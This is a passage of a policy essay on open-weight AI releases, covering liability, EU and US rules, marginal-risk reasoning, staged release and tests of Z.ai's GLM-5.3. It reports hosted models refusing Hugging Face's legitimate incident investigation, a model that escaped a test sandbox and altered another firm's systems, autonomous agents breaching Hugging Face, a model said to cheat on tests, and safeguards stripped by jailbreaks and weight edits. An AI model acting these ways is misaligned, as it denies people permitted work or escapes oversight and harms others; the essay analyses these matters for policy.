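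Their method for dividing the blame is less convincing. They suggest keeping a copy of the base model and running the same test on both versions. If the original behaves well under standard conditions, they think it reasonable to attribute the fault to the modifier. That works for one of their examples, a chatbot that learned a false accusation from a company's own files. But it would wrongly clear the developer of a refusal-only model, which declines a question about pathogens while a copy stripped of its refusals answers it with knowledge from the original training. For severe misuse, the test should compare the stripped copy with what an attacker could have extracted from the original.

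### The ban on intimate imagery and child abuse material

One European prohibition explicitly addresses missing safeguards. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026), new bans apply from 2 December 2026 to AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate imagery of identifiable people without their consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. The rules for suppliers depend on the system's purpose.

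Supplying a system intended to produce the material is illegal whatever safeguards it has. Supplying any other system is illegal only if it meets two conditions. Its design, training or capabilities must make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without "significant technical modification". It must also lack "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" that reliably prevent this and correct observed or reported misuse. These safeguards must be in place when the supplier provides the system, so it cannot defend a general-purpose image generator by saying that the generator was meant for landscapes and that others would add the filters.

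The preamble to the European Union regulation lists measures that could count, including cleaning the training data, refusal training, output filters and abuse detection. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Suppliers must also account for people getting around the measures without significant technical modification.

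Open release reduces only part of this duty. If people circumvent the safeguards, the supplier must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it distributed the system, and the preamble mentions open-source releases in this context. A developer that cannot change downloaded copies would not be required to. The duty to build in adequate protection beforehand makes no such allowance for how the system is distributed, and the AI Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not cover prohibited practices.

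How far the ban covers open weights depends on two unsettled points. First, it applies to AI systems, and a file of weights without an interface may count only as a model. Second, the legislature did not define "significant technical modification". If fine-tuning an image generator on a small set of pictures counts as significant, the ban does not cover a developer whose model produces the material only after such training. Since modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse material, that reading would leave much of the problem outside the ban. A better reading would consider how much skill and effort the modification takes, so that an easy and widely known change would not be significant.

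The Act separately covers anyone who uses a system to make the material, including anyone who gets round its safeguards to do so. Neither the user's breach nor the supplier's excuses the other. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, accepted that the harm is real but called the bans rushed and said lawmakers had bypassed the Act's existing procedure for revising its list of prohibitions. This may have caused some of the vagueness.

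### The White House review

After an executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House prepared a voluntary review of the cybersecurity risks of advanced models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported on 5 August that the review would not apply to open-weight models, citing three unnamed people familiar with the policy. The White House had not published the framework. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported that there were no plans to publish it and described the exemption as covering models made by American companies.

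If these reports are right, open models are exempt from the review entirely, even though only developers of hosted models could still act on a bad result after release.

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, describes an incident involving Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1. A testing company's error let the model reach the internet during a cybersecurity test, and it altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy thinks that decision should not exempt the new model from the same scrutiny. He opposes banning open models as a class, but thinks the government should be able to ban one that fails its assessment.

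The usual objection to reviewing an open model's safeguards is that anyone can remove them. Reviewers can address this by testing the model with its safeguards removed, and CAISI's work on Kimi K3 shows that the government can examine an open model before its release. MacCarthy answers instead that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models, by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their answers. This is true, but it is a weaker answer because a hosted provider can watch for both and close the accounts involved.

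MacCarthy also argues that a ban on dangerous weights could be enforced, because American law can reach the repositories and cloud companies that most people depend on. But a ban could not recover copies already downloaded, so a review is much more useful before publication than after.

### State laws and other countries

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not exempt open weights. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy. By release, the developer must publish a report that includes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies mainly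 on published safety plans and incident reports.

SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they assess and reduce risk, but it sets no maximum level of danger and doesn't require anyone's approval. A company could publish the refusal-only model if its own framework allowed that and it described the risks honestly. A company relying on other people's filters would still have to reconcile that with its published plan, which would make the downstream-safeguard defence harder to use carelessly. A model trained with as little compute as gpt-oss would fall far below the law's training-compute threshold.

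Congress could override state laws like these. Lau and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, a federal AI bill, to displace only state laws less strict than itself. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

Özcan and colleagues found that China's 2023 rules on generative AI services also apply to both open and closed models, although the rules deal mostly with matters such as content control and intellectual property and less with testing for dangerous capabilities. When they wrote in July 2025, the United Kingdom had no framework aimed at open-weight models, so neither the condition of a developer's weights at release nor its plans for later safeguards had any particular legal effect there.

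## The benefits of open release and the added risk it causes

Few of these statutes stop a developer from publishing its weights, so the decision usually depends on the fifth premise of the downstream-safeguard defence, that the benefits of release justify whatever risk remains. A weaker version of this premise is plausible, because open weights do a great deal of good and, for many models, the added danger is small enough to accept. The premise cannot be right as stated, though, because no benefit justifies an unlimited risk.

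### What people gain from open weights

Privacy is the clearest benefit. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send patient records to anyone. The provider of a hosted model can promise to protect those records, but AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, calls such promises "parchment guarantees". The hospital can also keep using the model if its developer raises prices or goes out of business.

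People who know a subject or a language well can adapt an open model themselves. The commentary counts more than 38,000 modified versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. Open weights also help countries that lack computing power. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics processors used for AI. In other countries, a small open model can run on an ordinary server.

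Open release also benefits researchers. Ramakrishnan notes that interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model, generally needs the weights because a programming interface is not enough. Dombrowski and colleagues could measure the safety gap in Llama and Qwen because Meta and Alibaba had published the weights. Much of the evidence against relying on refusals therefore exists because of open release.

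The argument that open release invites outside scrutiny comes from open-source software, where strangers read the code, find flaws and send in corrections. It applies only partly to AI models, because nobody can read billions of weights the way a programmer reads code. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) blame the software world for the habit of calling AI simply "open" or "closed", when a developer can release some components and withhold others. The hospital needs only the weights, but an outsider who wants to check whether a developer really filtered out hazardous biology needs the training data.

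### The investigation at Hugging Face

The best recent example of an open model helping defenders comes from Hugging Face. In July 2026, autonomous AI agents broke into its systems, stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what the agents had done.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the team first sent the records to hosted models. The requests were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) later reported that the hosted models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own servers. The team finished in hours what would usually take days, and neither the attack data nor the credentials in it left the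 company.

This benefit is real, but the evidence is a first-hand account of one incident from a company whose business is distributing open models. The hosted models failed because they refused, and nothing suggests they lacked the ability. A provider could solve that problem by verifying investigators in advance and relaxing the safeguards for them, though investigators would still have to send the data to the provider. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

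When Hugging Face published this account, it did not know which model had attacked it. OpenAI later said that a combination of its own models was responsible, including one it had not yet released, so the attack does not show that open weights help attackers. The investigation also does not show that open weights help defenders more than attackers, since an attacker could run GLM-5.2 just as privately as Hugging Face did.

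### The open letter and Amodei's reply

Eight days after Hugging Face's disclosure, a group of companies published a letter defending open models. Nvidia's copy, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), first had 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face. Microsoft's later copy, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has more than 250, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Anthropic is not on either list.

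The letter says that open weights let universities, startups and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own or paying top prices for every task. It says they also increase competition in models, chips, cloud services and applications, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. It concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of the weights and modified versions are hard to trace. But it opposes prohibition, arguing that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. It asks policymakers to give startups and researchers more computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions".

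In his reply, which Anthropic published, Amodei agreed with much of this. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open weights. He disagreed that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worried most about biology, where a capable enough model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He wanted mandatory testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, exempting weaker ones, such as those from startups and universities.

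The two sides are closer than the publicity suggested. The letter argues against a ban that Amodei did not want, and it hedges some of the claims he attacked, saying for instance that openness "may be" an important path to safety. They differ more on when to act, since the letter favours protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and Amodei wants answers before release. He is right about the most dangerous models, because a developer that waits for demonstrated harm cannot then withdraw the weights that caused it.

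The signatories also expect a broad community to find weaknesses in open models, develop safeguards and improve them over time. Some of the signatories' customers will certainly benefit from that work. But this expectation repeats the third premise of the downstream-safeguard defence, and the letter does not commit any signatory to doing the work or to holding a model back until someone has done it.

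### Who gains, and what Washington wants

Almost everyone in this argument has money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models, and open models spread demand for chips beyond a handful of large developers. Meta and Mistral publish open models. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to hosted models, so they could gain from rules that make open release harder. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, see a danger of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competition. OpenAI has interests on both sides. Axios reported that it was warning policymakers about powerful open models, but it also publishes gpt-oss and later signed the letter.

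These interests do not make anyone's argument wrong, but they are a good reason to trust test results over either side's general assurances.

A White House official said on 24 November 2026 that "strong support" for open weights was the Trump administration's clear and long-standing policy, according to *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. The administration sees open models as a cheaper and dependable option for startups. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that President Trump and Vice-President Vance had intervened in the Nvidia board's decision to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive, partly because they saw him as the protector of American open models.

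That support does not extend to Chinese models. The administration was considering a rule requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese AI. Two Republican House committee chairs wanted to go further and bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models. These measures may serve other purposes, but they do little about misuse. As Amodei pointed out, a dangerous open model poses the same risk wherever it comes from.

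### What marginal risk measures

A developer deciding whether to publish needs to know the marginal risk of the release. For a particular harm over a particular period:

marginal risk = probability of harm with the release − probability of harm without it

Both probabilities already include the effect of whatever defenders do. If a release helps security teams more than it helps attackers, it makes the harm less likely, so its marginal risk is negative. The letter's signatories believe roughly this about cybersecurity. If Amodei is right about biology, the marginal risk of releasing a sufficiently capable model is positive and may be large.

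Nobody can observe these probabilities, so developers compare capabilities instead, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss. The choice of comparison matters a great deal. NTIA's *Background*, a chapter in a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, counts a risk as marginal only if it passes three comparisons:

1. It is greater with open weights than with closed models.
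2. It is greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from less capable AI.
3. It is greater than the risk from weights that developers have already released.

The first comparison requires care. A hosted model may be safer than an open one with the same score because its provider keeps control of it. The third comparison has a different weakness when several developers apply it in turn.

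### Five releases that each add a little

Suppose, using invented figures, that the yearly probability of a serious attack is 1%. Five developers then publish open models, one after another. Each model raises the probability by 0.4 percentage points, and every developer follows the same rule, which permits any release that adds less than 0.5 points to the current level.

| Release | Probability before | Probability after | Points added | Relative increase |
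|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0% | 1.4% | 0.4 | 40% |
| Second | 1.4% | 1.8% | 0.4 | 29% |
| Third | 1.8% | 2.2% | 0.4 | 22% |
| Fourth | 2.2% | 2.6% | 0.4 | 18% |
| Fifth | 2.6% | 3.0% | 0.4 | 15% |

All five releases pass, and together they triple the probability of an attack. If the attack would kill 10,000 people, each release adds 40 expected deaths a year, and the five together add 200. A developer that reported only the relative increase would make the fifth release look less than half as serious as the first, although both add the same risk.

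Each developer's calculation is correct. The fifth cannot undo the first four releases, so 2.6% is the right baseline for its own decision. But a government choosing a rule for all five should compare the 3% it would end up with to the 1% it started from.

One remedy is to limit the total added risk. If the government allowed one percentage point above the original 1%, the first two releases would fit and the third would not. The third developer could rightly object that its model is no more dangerous than the first, but it would be refused for the same reason that a lorry has to wait when a bridge is already carrying its maximum load. A more serious problem is that developers might rush, because a shared limit rewards whoever publishes first. The government would also need to revise the limit as defences improve, for example after a better vaccine is developed, without raising it merely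 because another model has appeared.

Something like this has happened with capabilities, though not with measured risk. The cyber capabilities of open models rose from gpt-oss to GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3 within a year, and comparing each new model only with the previous one would not show the total increase.

### Whether someone else would release it anyway

A developer may argue that the risk will rise even if it withholds its model, because someone else will release an equal one. This is sometimes true, and one more release adds very little risk if the same people can already download an equal model. American developers have some reason to expect such competition, since Chinese companies now dominate open-weight AI. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restrictions in one country are unlikely to contain files that anyone can copy across borders, and that these restrictions may push users towards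 unmonitored suppliers if there is no supervised alternative.

But the rival model must have equal extractable capability and arrive at about the same time. In the example, the fifth developer's release would add 0.4 points over a year. If a rival is certain to publish an equal model six months later, and the risk is spread evenly over the year, the release still adds 0.2 points before the rival catches up. If the rival would publish on the same day but has only a 50% chance of publishing, the expected addition is also 0.2 points. A delay can be useful in cybersecurity, where six months would give defenders time to repair some of the flaws that the model can find.

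Developers tend to overlook that the argument also applies to benefits. If a rival would publish an equal model anyway, hospitals and researchers would still get one, so this developer's release adds little good as well as little harm. The developer has to account for the rival's model when estimating both. NTIA defined marginal benefits in the same way as marginal risks, which rules out considering the rival's model only when counting the risks.

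Suppose five developers hold equally dangerous models and each expects the others to publish. Each is right that holding back alone would achieve nothing, so all five publish. If all five had held back, there would have been no dangerous open model. The replacement argument is true for each developer only because the others also accept it. Developers in that position need a common rule, and Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work. He thinks China might cooperate to prevent AI-assisted biological weapons because that is in its own interest.

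Even if a rival would have released an equal model anyway, so that a developer's release adds little harm, the developer may still be to blame. A pharmacist who sells poison to an obvious poisoner is still to blame if the shop next door would have sold it too, because he supplied the poison. An open-weight developer knows far less about its users than this pharmacist knows about his customer, which may reduce its blame, but that is true whether or not it has rivals. A rival's model could also reduce the developer's blame if the developer had good evidence that the model was equal to its own and already widely available, since it could then reasonably expect its own release to do little harm. A guess that somebody would probably publish such a model eventually should not reduce its blame much.

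### The American advice of 2024

In July 2024, NTIA (2024) advised the US government to monitor open models for risks, but not to restrict the weights of "currently available systems". NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* opposed restrictions "at this time", advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence so that it could respond quickly, and kept open the option of restricting certain classes of model later.

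This was reasonable advice about the models of 2024, but it should not settle arguments about newer ones. NTIA warned that its report offered little insight into future releases. It also recognized that the evidence needed to justify restricting a model might arrive only after its release. In the *Background* chapter, it added that distributing an unsafe open model is not wise just because equally unsafe systems exist.

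The models have since become much more capable, as the tests of the modified gpt-oss and of Kimi K3 showed. In August 2025, the AI Frontiers commentary said that even the best models gave bad actors only "negligible advantages". That claim is harder to defend now, at least for cyberattacks. The new results are the sort of evidence that NTIA wanted the government to gather, but they do not prove that it should restrict open weights, since performance in a simulation is not the same as harm in the world.

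The government has followed this advice unevenly. CAISI's tests of Kimi K3 before its planned release were a good example of the monitoring NTIA had in mind. But open models are exempt from the voluntary review, so nobody has to let the government test the next one before its release.

### Whether a free model deserves less care

The law professor Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, thinks that people on both sides have tacitly assumed that open-source AI is immune from liability, so critics spend their time disputing whether a given model really counts as open source. Choi traces the assumption to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that shielded charities from lawsuits over harm they had carelessly caused. Modern tort law no longer gives charities this protection, and he sees no reason to give it to developers who release their models for free, as most open-weight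 developers do. The ordinary reasons for requiring care still apply, even though the developer may be generous and the public may benefit greatly.

*Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) compares free code with donated food. Spoiled meat is just as poisonous when it is given to a food bank as when it is sold. Under the common law, the charitable nature of a donation is a "nonfactor" in deciding who is liable. Legislatures later protected donors, but only within limits.

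Choi also uses XZ Utils to show how widely a free product can spread danger. A single unpaid volunteer maintained this data-compression tool, which is installed on hundreds of millions of computers. Over about three years, people using false names won his trust, took over the project and planted a backdoor in an update. Another volunteer happened to notice it in time. A company that can afford to train a large model has much less claim to sympathy than a hobbyist with no staff or budget.

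The argument against liability is that it would deter useful releases. The AI Frontiers commentary argues that uncertain rules hurt open developers most, because closed developers control how people use their models and can comply more easily. Open developers face claims over uses they never see, with little guidance on what counts as reasonable care. Ramakrishnan adds that when a product benefits many people who do not pay its maker, strict liability makes the maker bear all the costs while receiving only part of the benefit. He cites vaccines, which some makers probably stopped producing because of liability until legislation protected them. Open developers give away even more of their product's value, so this concern is serious.

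Some scholars reply that governments should keep strict liability and subsidise the useful activity separately. Ramakrishnan doubts this would work for AI. A general subsidy would not stop a developer from holding back a particular useful ability that exposed it to lawsuits, and a subsidy aimed at each such ability would be very hard to design. He prefers negligence, under which a court can count benefits to strangers when deciding whether a release was reasonable. In one of his examples, a model teaches programming so well that a beginner uses the lessons to break into a digital wallet. He thinks it implausible that the developer should pay merely because its model made the theft possible. But he also calls the view that developers should never be liable for enabling misuse "indefensible".

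Choi is right that giving a model away does not remove the duty of care, but his critics have a point that a free release may do enough good to make a moderate risk reasonable. The benefits should count because they help people, so they would count just as much if the developer charged for the download. Legislatures could address the complaint about uncertainty by protecting open developers that test for foreseeable misuse and document their decision, much as they gave limited protection to food donors. The AI Frontiers commentary itself says that governments could, if necessary, require outside evaluations and a documented decision before a frontier release.

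### Which benefits need the hazard

A benefit can justify a hazardous capability only if people would lose the benefit without that capability. Most of the refusal-only model's usual benefits do not depend on its expert knowledge of biology or software vulnerabilities.

| Benefit | Does it need the hazardous capability in public weights? |
|---|---|
| Keeping patient or customer records private | No, for most work |
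| Lower prices and a choice of suppliers | Mostly not |
| Adapting a model to a language or trade | Rarely |
| Research into how models work | Mostly not, though research on the hazard itself does |
| Vaccine and virology research | Sometimes, but only for a fairly small number of laboratories |
| Finding and repairing software flaws | Often, and for a very large number of organisations |

The hospital in the first row wants a model that can summarise notes without sending them anywhere, and filtering out the most dangerous virology would hardly affect that use. A filtered model can also still compete with a hosted one by undercutting it on price. So when a company cites privacy and competition to defend releasing the refusal-only model, it is mostly citing benefits that a safer, filtered model would also have provided. This assumes that filtering works at the model's scale, which *Deep Ignorance*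 makes plausible but which remains unproven for the largest models.

Vaccine researchers have a better claim to hazardous virology knowledge, but a developer can identify most of the laboratories that need it. Publishing that knowledge to everyone to reach a few hundred specialists adds a great deal of risk for a benefit the developer could provide in other ways.

The letter's argument is strongest in cybersecurity, where the case for removing hazardous knowledge from models is hardest to make. Almost every organisation with a computer network has something to defend, and small firms cannot all expect special arrangements with an AI company. Hugging Face needed a model that could interpret attack commands, and one with no knowledge of hacking would have been useless to it.

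Defenders still have to act on what a model finds. Choi (2025) cites an audit in which 14% of the software projects examined contained vulnerabilities more than ten years old. More than two years after its discovery, a severe flaw called Log4Shell was still among the 15 that attackers exploited most routinely. An open model that finds flaws quickly will help companies that repair them quickly, but it may harm companies that leave them unrepaired for years, because attackers can use the same model to look for them.

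## Staged release and other ways to put safeguards first

Organisations that take months to repair their software would benefit from getting a flaw-finding model before attackers do. A developer can arrange this by giving the model to defenders first and publishing the weights later, if at all. Several kinds of release plan put the safeguard before the hazard in this way, reversing the order that the downstream-safeguard defence proposes.

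### A condition and a promise

A developer sets a condition for release if it says it will publish the weights only after outside testers have tried and failed to get dangerous help from the model. Mistral's 2023 statement that it looked forward to working with the community on guardrails was at most a promise.

The difference between making a safeguard a condition of release and promising to add it later matters most when the safeguard fails or never arrives. If the developer only promised it, the weights are already public and other people bear the risk. If it was a condition, the weights stay on the developer's servers and the developer bears the burden of the delay, which gives it a much stronger reason to finish the safeguard.

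Delaying a release is different from making it conditional, although both hold the weights back for a while. A developer that will publish in two weeks whatever the tests show has set a date but no condition for release.

### Ways to hold something back

Many experts favour starting with a closed model and opening it up as confidence in its safety grows, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Under staged access, a developer first gives the model to a small vetted group, then widens access as the model meets set conditions. Testers can find faults while the developer can still fix them, and security teams can use the model to look for flaws in their own software. Most of this protection ends when the weights become public, but software flaws that have been repaired stay repaired, so staged access is more useful in cybersecurity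 than in biology.

With vetted download, only approved users receive the weights, which they can run or study privately. This protects against casual misuse until somebody leaks a copy. Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted the weights publicly within weeks.

A developer can also host the model first and publish the weights later. While it hosts the model, it can see how people try to misuse it and improve the refusals. Once it publishes the weights, its filters and monitoring no longer protect against anyone who runs their own copy. Users of a hosted model cannot freely retrain it, so months of hosting without trouble are little evidence of how well the weights will resist tampering, and the developer has to test that separately.

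The remaining option is to publish a less capable version and keep the strongest one on the developer's servers. OpenAI did roughly this in 2025, when it published gpt-oss but kept ChatGPT Agent, which it was treating as High in biology, as a hosted model. This protection does not depend on users' honesty, because they cannot switch on an ability that the weights lack. It ends when someone trains the missing ability into the weights, which may take little additional training if the published version was only just below the dangerous level.

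### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

In November 2026, Tse and colleagues published a non-binding framework that tries to turn such options into a procedure. Five of its eight contributors work at Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety and governance organisation. The other three work at Z.ai, so a company that publishes open weights helped to write the standards for its own releases.

It judges a release on four dimensions:

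- Deployment environment covers where people will run the model and who oversees them. For open weights, this could be a hospital or an unmonitored private server.
- Threat source covers who or what might cause harm. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and note that an open release reaches all of them at once.
- Enabling capability covers the abilities that make a particular harm possible. For open weights, this means extractable capability.
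- Societal resilience covers how well a society can withstand the harm and recover, for example because companies that make DNA to order check for dangerous sequences.

A release crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together create more risk than the society's resilience can absorb; no dimension has its own threshold. The same model could therefore be unacceptable now and acceptable after defences improve. Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of "the receiving society", but anyone in any country can download published weights, so a developer should consider the places least able to cope, not just its home market.

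The framework's lower capability threshold for open models follows from its first two dimensions, because open models run in less controlled environments and reach more people who might modify them. The principle is sound, but the framework does not specify how much lower the threshold should be, so a developer could accept the principle and change almost nothing.

They also suggest that safety work by the wider community might allow thresholds to rise over time. That is reasonable if the protections already exist, but developers who counted protections they merely expected would again be relying on the downstream-safeguard defence.

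The framework then sorts models into three zones.

| Zone | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for versions that someone has stripped of safeguards or fine-tuned for harm | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring through whatever feedback is available |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with protective measures by the developer and hosting platforms | Restrict or stage the release, for example through vetted access, or host the model while evaluating whether to publish |
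| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release |

The green zone's requirement about modified versions is the best part of the framework. The research base model would meet it, but the refusal-only model would not. The company behind the refusal-only model could not defend itself by blaming whoever removed the refusals, because under the framework, that risk counts before release.

The yellow zone is less clear, because Tse and colleagues do not say what has to change before a staged release can end in full publication. Waiting alone does not make a model safer. Since full publication belongs to the green zone, the model presumably has to qualify for that zone first, either because defences have improved or because the developer has removed some of the hazardous capability.

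Tse and colleagues also leave open who is responsible when somebody modifies a released model to cause harm, a question the downstream-safeguard defence is meant to settle. They leave out the risk of AI systems escaping human control, because they see no substantial evidence that open release increases it. They ask developers to review whether small risks are adding up across releases, but set no limit on the total. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, they can only recommend that the wider ecosystem respond.

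### GLM-5.3 before publication

The framework presents Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. When Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026, it said the weights would follow in about two weeks. In a launch post quoted by traeai, the company acknowledged "clear dual-use risks" and said selected security partners would evaluate the model first in controlled settings. It limited the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to partners and verified users, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

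A Concordia AI researcher praised the delay at the time. The researcher, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed that no Chinese lab had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying open weights.

The stages were less separate than the framework suggests. Tse and colleagues describe vetted partners getting access first, with broader access and the API coming later. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reported that the model was available through Z.ai's coding products and API from the start. If so, Z.ai staged access to the weights and some sensitive functions, while other customers could already use the rest of the model.

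Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that the model has the same base as the earlier GLM-5.2 and that all its gains come from later training. It also says the cyber capability developed faster than Z.ai expected. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks. Z.ai was therefore trying to improve this skill, though it may have been surprised by how good the model became. It could have considered releasing a version without the cyber practice, although training in programming might have produced some of the same ability.

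### What the tests found after publication

Cornelißen (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3* that the weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August. A month later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in an Anthropic report, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that the model's weak safeguards significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors. They also accepted that the same capabilities could help defenders.

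Kumari (2026) reports the main results in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. GLM-5.3 built complete working exploits for part of Google's Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offers only to vetted users, succeeded in 56. GLM-5.3 refused a directly malicious request, but simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests. When the researchers altered the weights, refusals fell from above 90% to about 2% or 3% on two of the three sets of harmful requests, and the model kept most of its general scientific ability. Other developers published their own modified versions within days of the launch.

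Outside evaluators broadly agreed about GLM-5.3's capability. On 17 September, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released and put it about four months behind the American frontier. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular tested the official weights on 13 simulated attacks. The model completed three at least once and refused none of the 13. Anthropic had found that it refused a plainly malicious request, so its refusals seem to depend heavily on how the user presents the task.

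GLM-5.3 was still well behind the best hosted models. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment by Irregular, though the two models' tests were not identical. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Irregular's findings.

A practical objection is that few people can run the model. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* points out that an altered copy would need enormous computing power to run at a useful speed. This rules out most hobbyists but not a criminal group that can rent servers. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, used public information about two known flaws to combine them into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. Anthropic put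 the cost at $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

Both companies have a commercial interest in how people judge the release. Anthropic sells hosted models and, according to Tom's Hardware, is considering a stock-market listing. Anthropic's capability results are easier to trust because CAISI's were similar. Its comparison of safeguards is less even because nobody outside Anthropic can alter Claude's weights. Part of the difference therefore comes from the form of release, though the difference is real and would help an attacker.

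Z.ai is listed in Hong Kong, and KrASIA reports that its shares rose more than 2,000% between January and late June, as GLM-5.2 drew attention for approaching the leading American models. That gave the company a reason to publish its next model quickly. But it had also helped write the framework, which gave it a chance to describe its own delay as good practice.

### What two weeks achieved

The delay gave Z.ai time to test and strengthen its safeguards, and its partners time to examine the model. Some of that work may have made the published model safer. But Z.ai had described several protections: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training came with the weights, and Anthropic and others removed it.

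Publication also made verifying users pointless, because anyone with the hardware could now run the model without applying. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary limits with OpenAI and Anthropic's standing requirement that organisations register to use the most capable models for exploiting security flaws. One restriction outlasted the release, a licence term that requires certain large hosting companies to pass a Z.ai security review, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI*. This could discourage careless hosting, though not private misuse.

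Defenders probably needed more time. Working with Chinese security teams, Z.ai had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. My Big Plunge reports that only 53 were public at the announcement, and that most of the others were under embargo while Z.ai notified the projects. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, but Z.ai released the weights after 14. Some projects may have quietly fixed flaws in that time, but many flaws were probably still open when anyone could download a model capable of finding them.

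Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview for longer, and Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. But about five months after the model was announced, the same researchers were writing about an open model with similar skills. A developer controls how long it withholds its own weights, but the advantage to defenders also depends on when a competitor publishes a similar model.

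### Duties after sale

In ordinary product law, a manufacturer's responsibilities can continue after it sells something. Under Section 10 of the 1998 Restatement, a seller that learns of a substantial danger may have to warn people about it. This applies if a reasonable seller would do so, which depends on whether:

- the seller can identify the people who need the warning;
- those people are probably unaware of the danger;
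- the warning can reach them and they can act on it;
- the risk is great enough to justify the trouble.

Section 11, on recalls, is narrower. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order specifically requires the recall or the seller starts one voluntarily, and the seller then acts unreasonably in carrying it out.

A developer could meet a duty to warn for some of its users by posting a notice on the download page. But it usually has no list of who holds copies, whereas a carmaker can find most owners through registration records. A recall works even less well, because an attacker, unlike a driver with faulty brakes, wants to keep his copy of the model.

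As AISI notes, publishing the weights permanently ends most of a developer's control. The developer can still report newly found software flaws to the people who can fix them. Tse and colleagues also suggest watching public repositories for dangerous derivatives and studying abuse of hosted models to learn how people might be misusing downloaded ones.

These steps are useful, but they are a weak substitute for a recall. A developer that gives up more control at release should have to establish more beforehand.

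### The questions a release plan must answer

If the company behind the refusal-only model writes a release plan before publishing the weights, it should start by naming the safeguard it relies on and stating whether that safeguard is in the weights. A long list of protections can be misleading if most of them stay on the company's servers.

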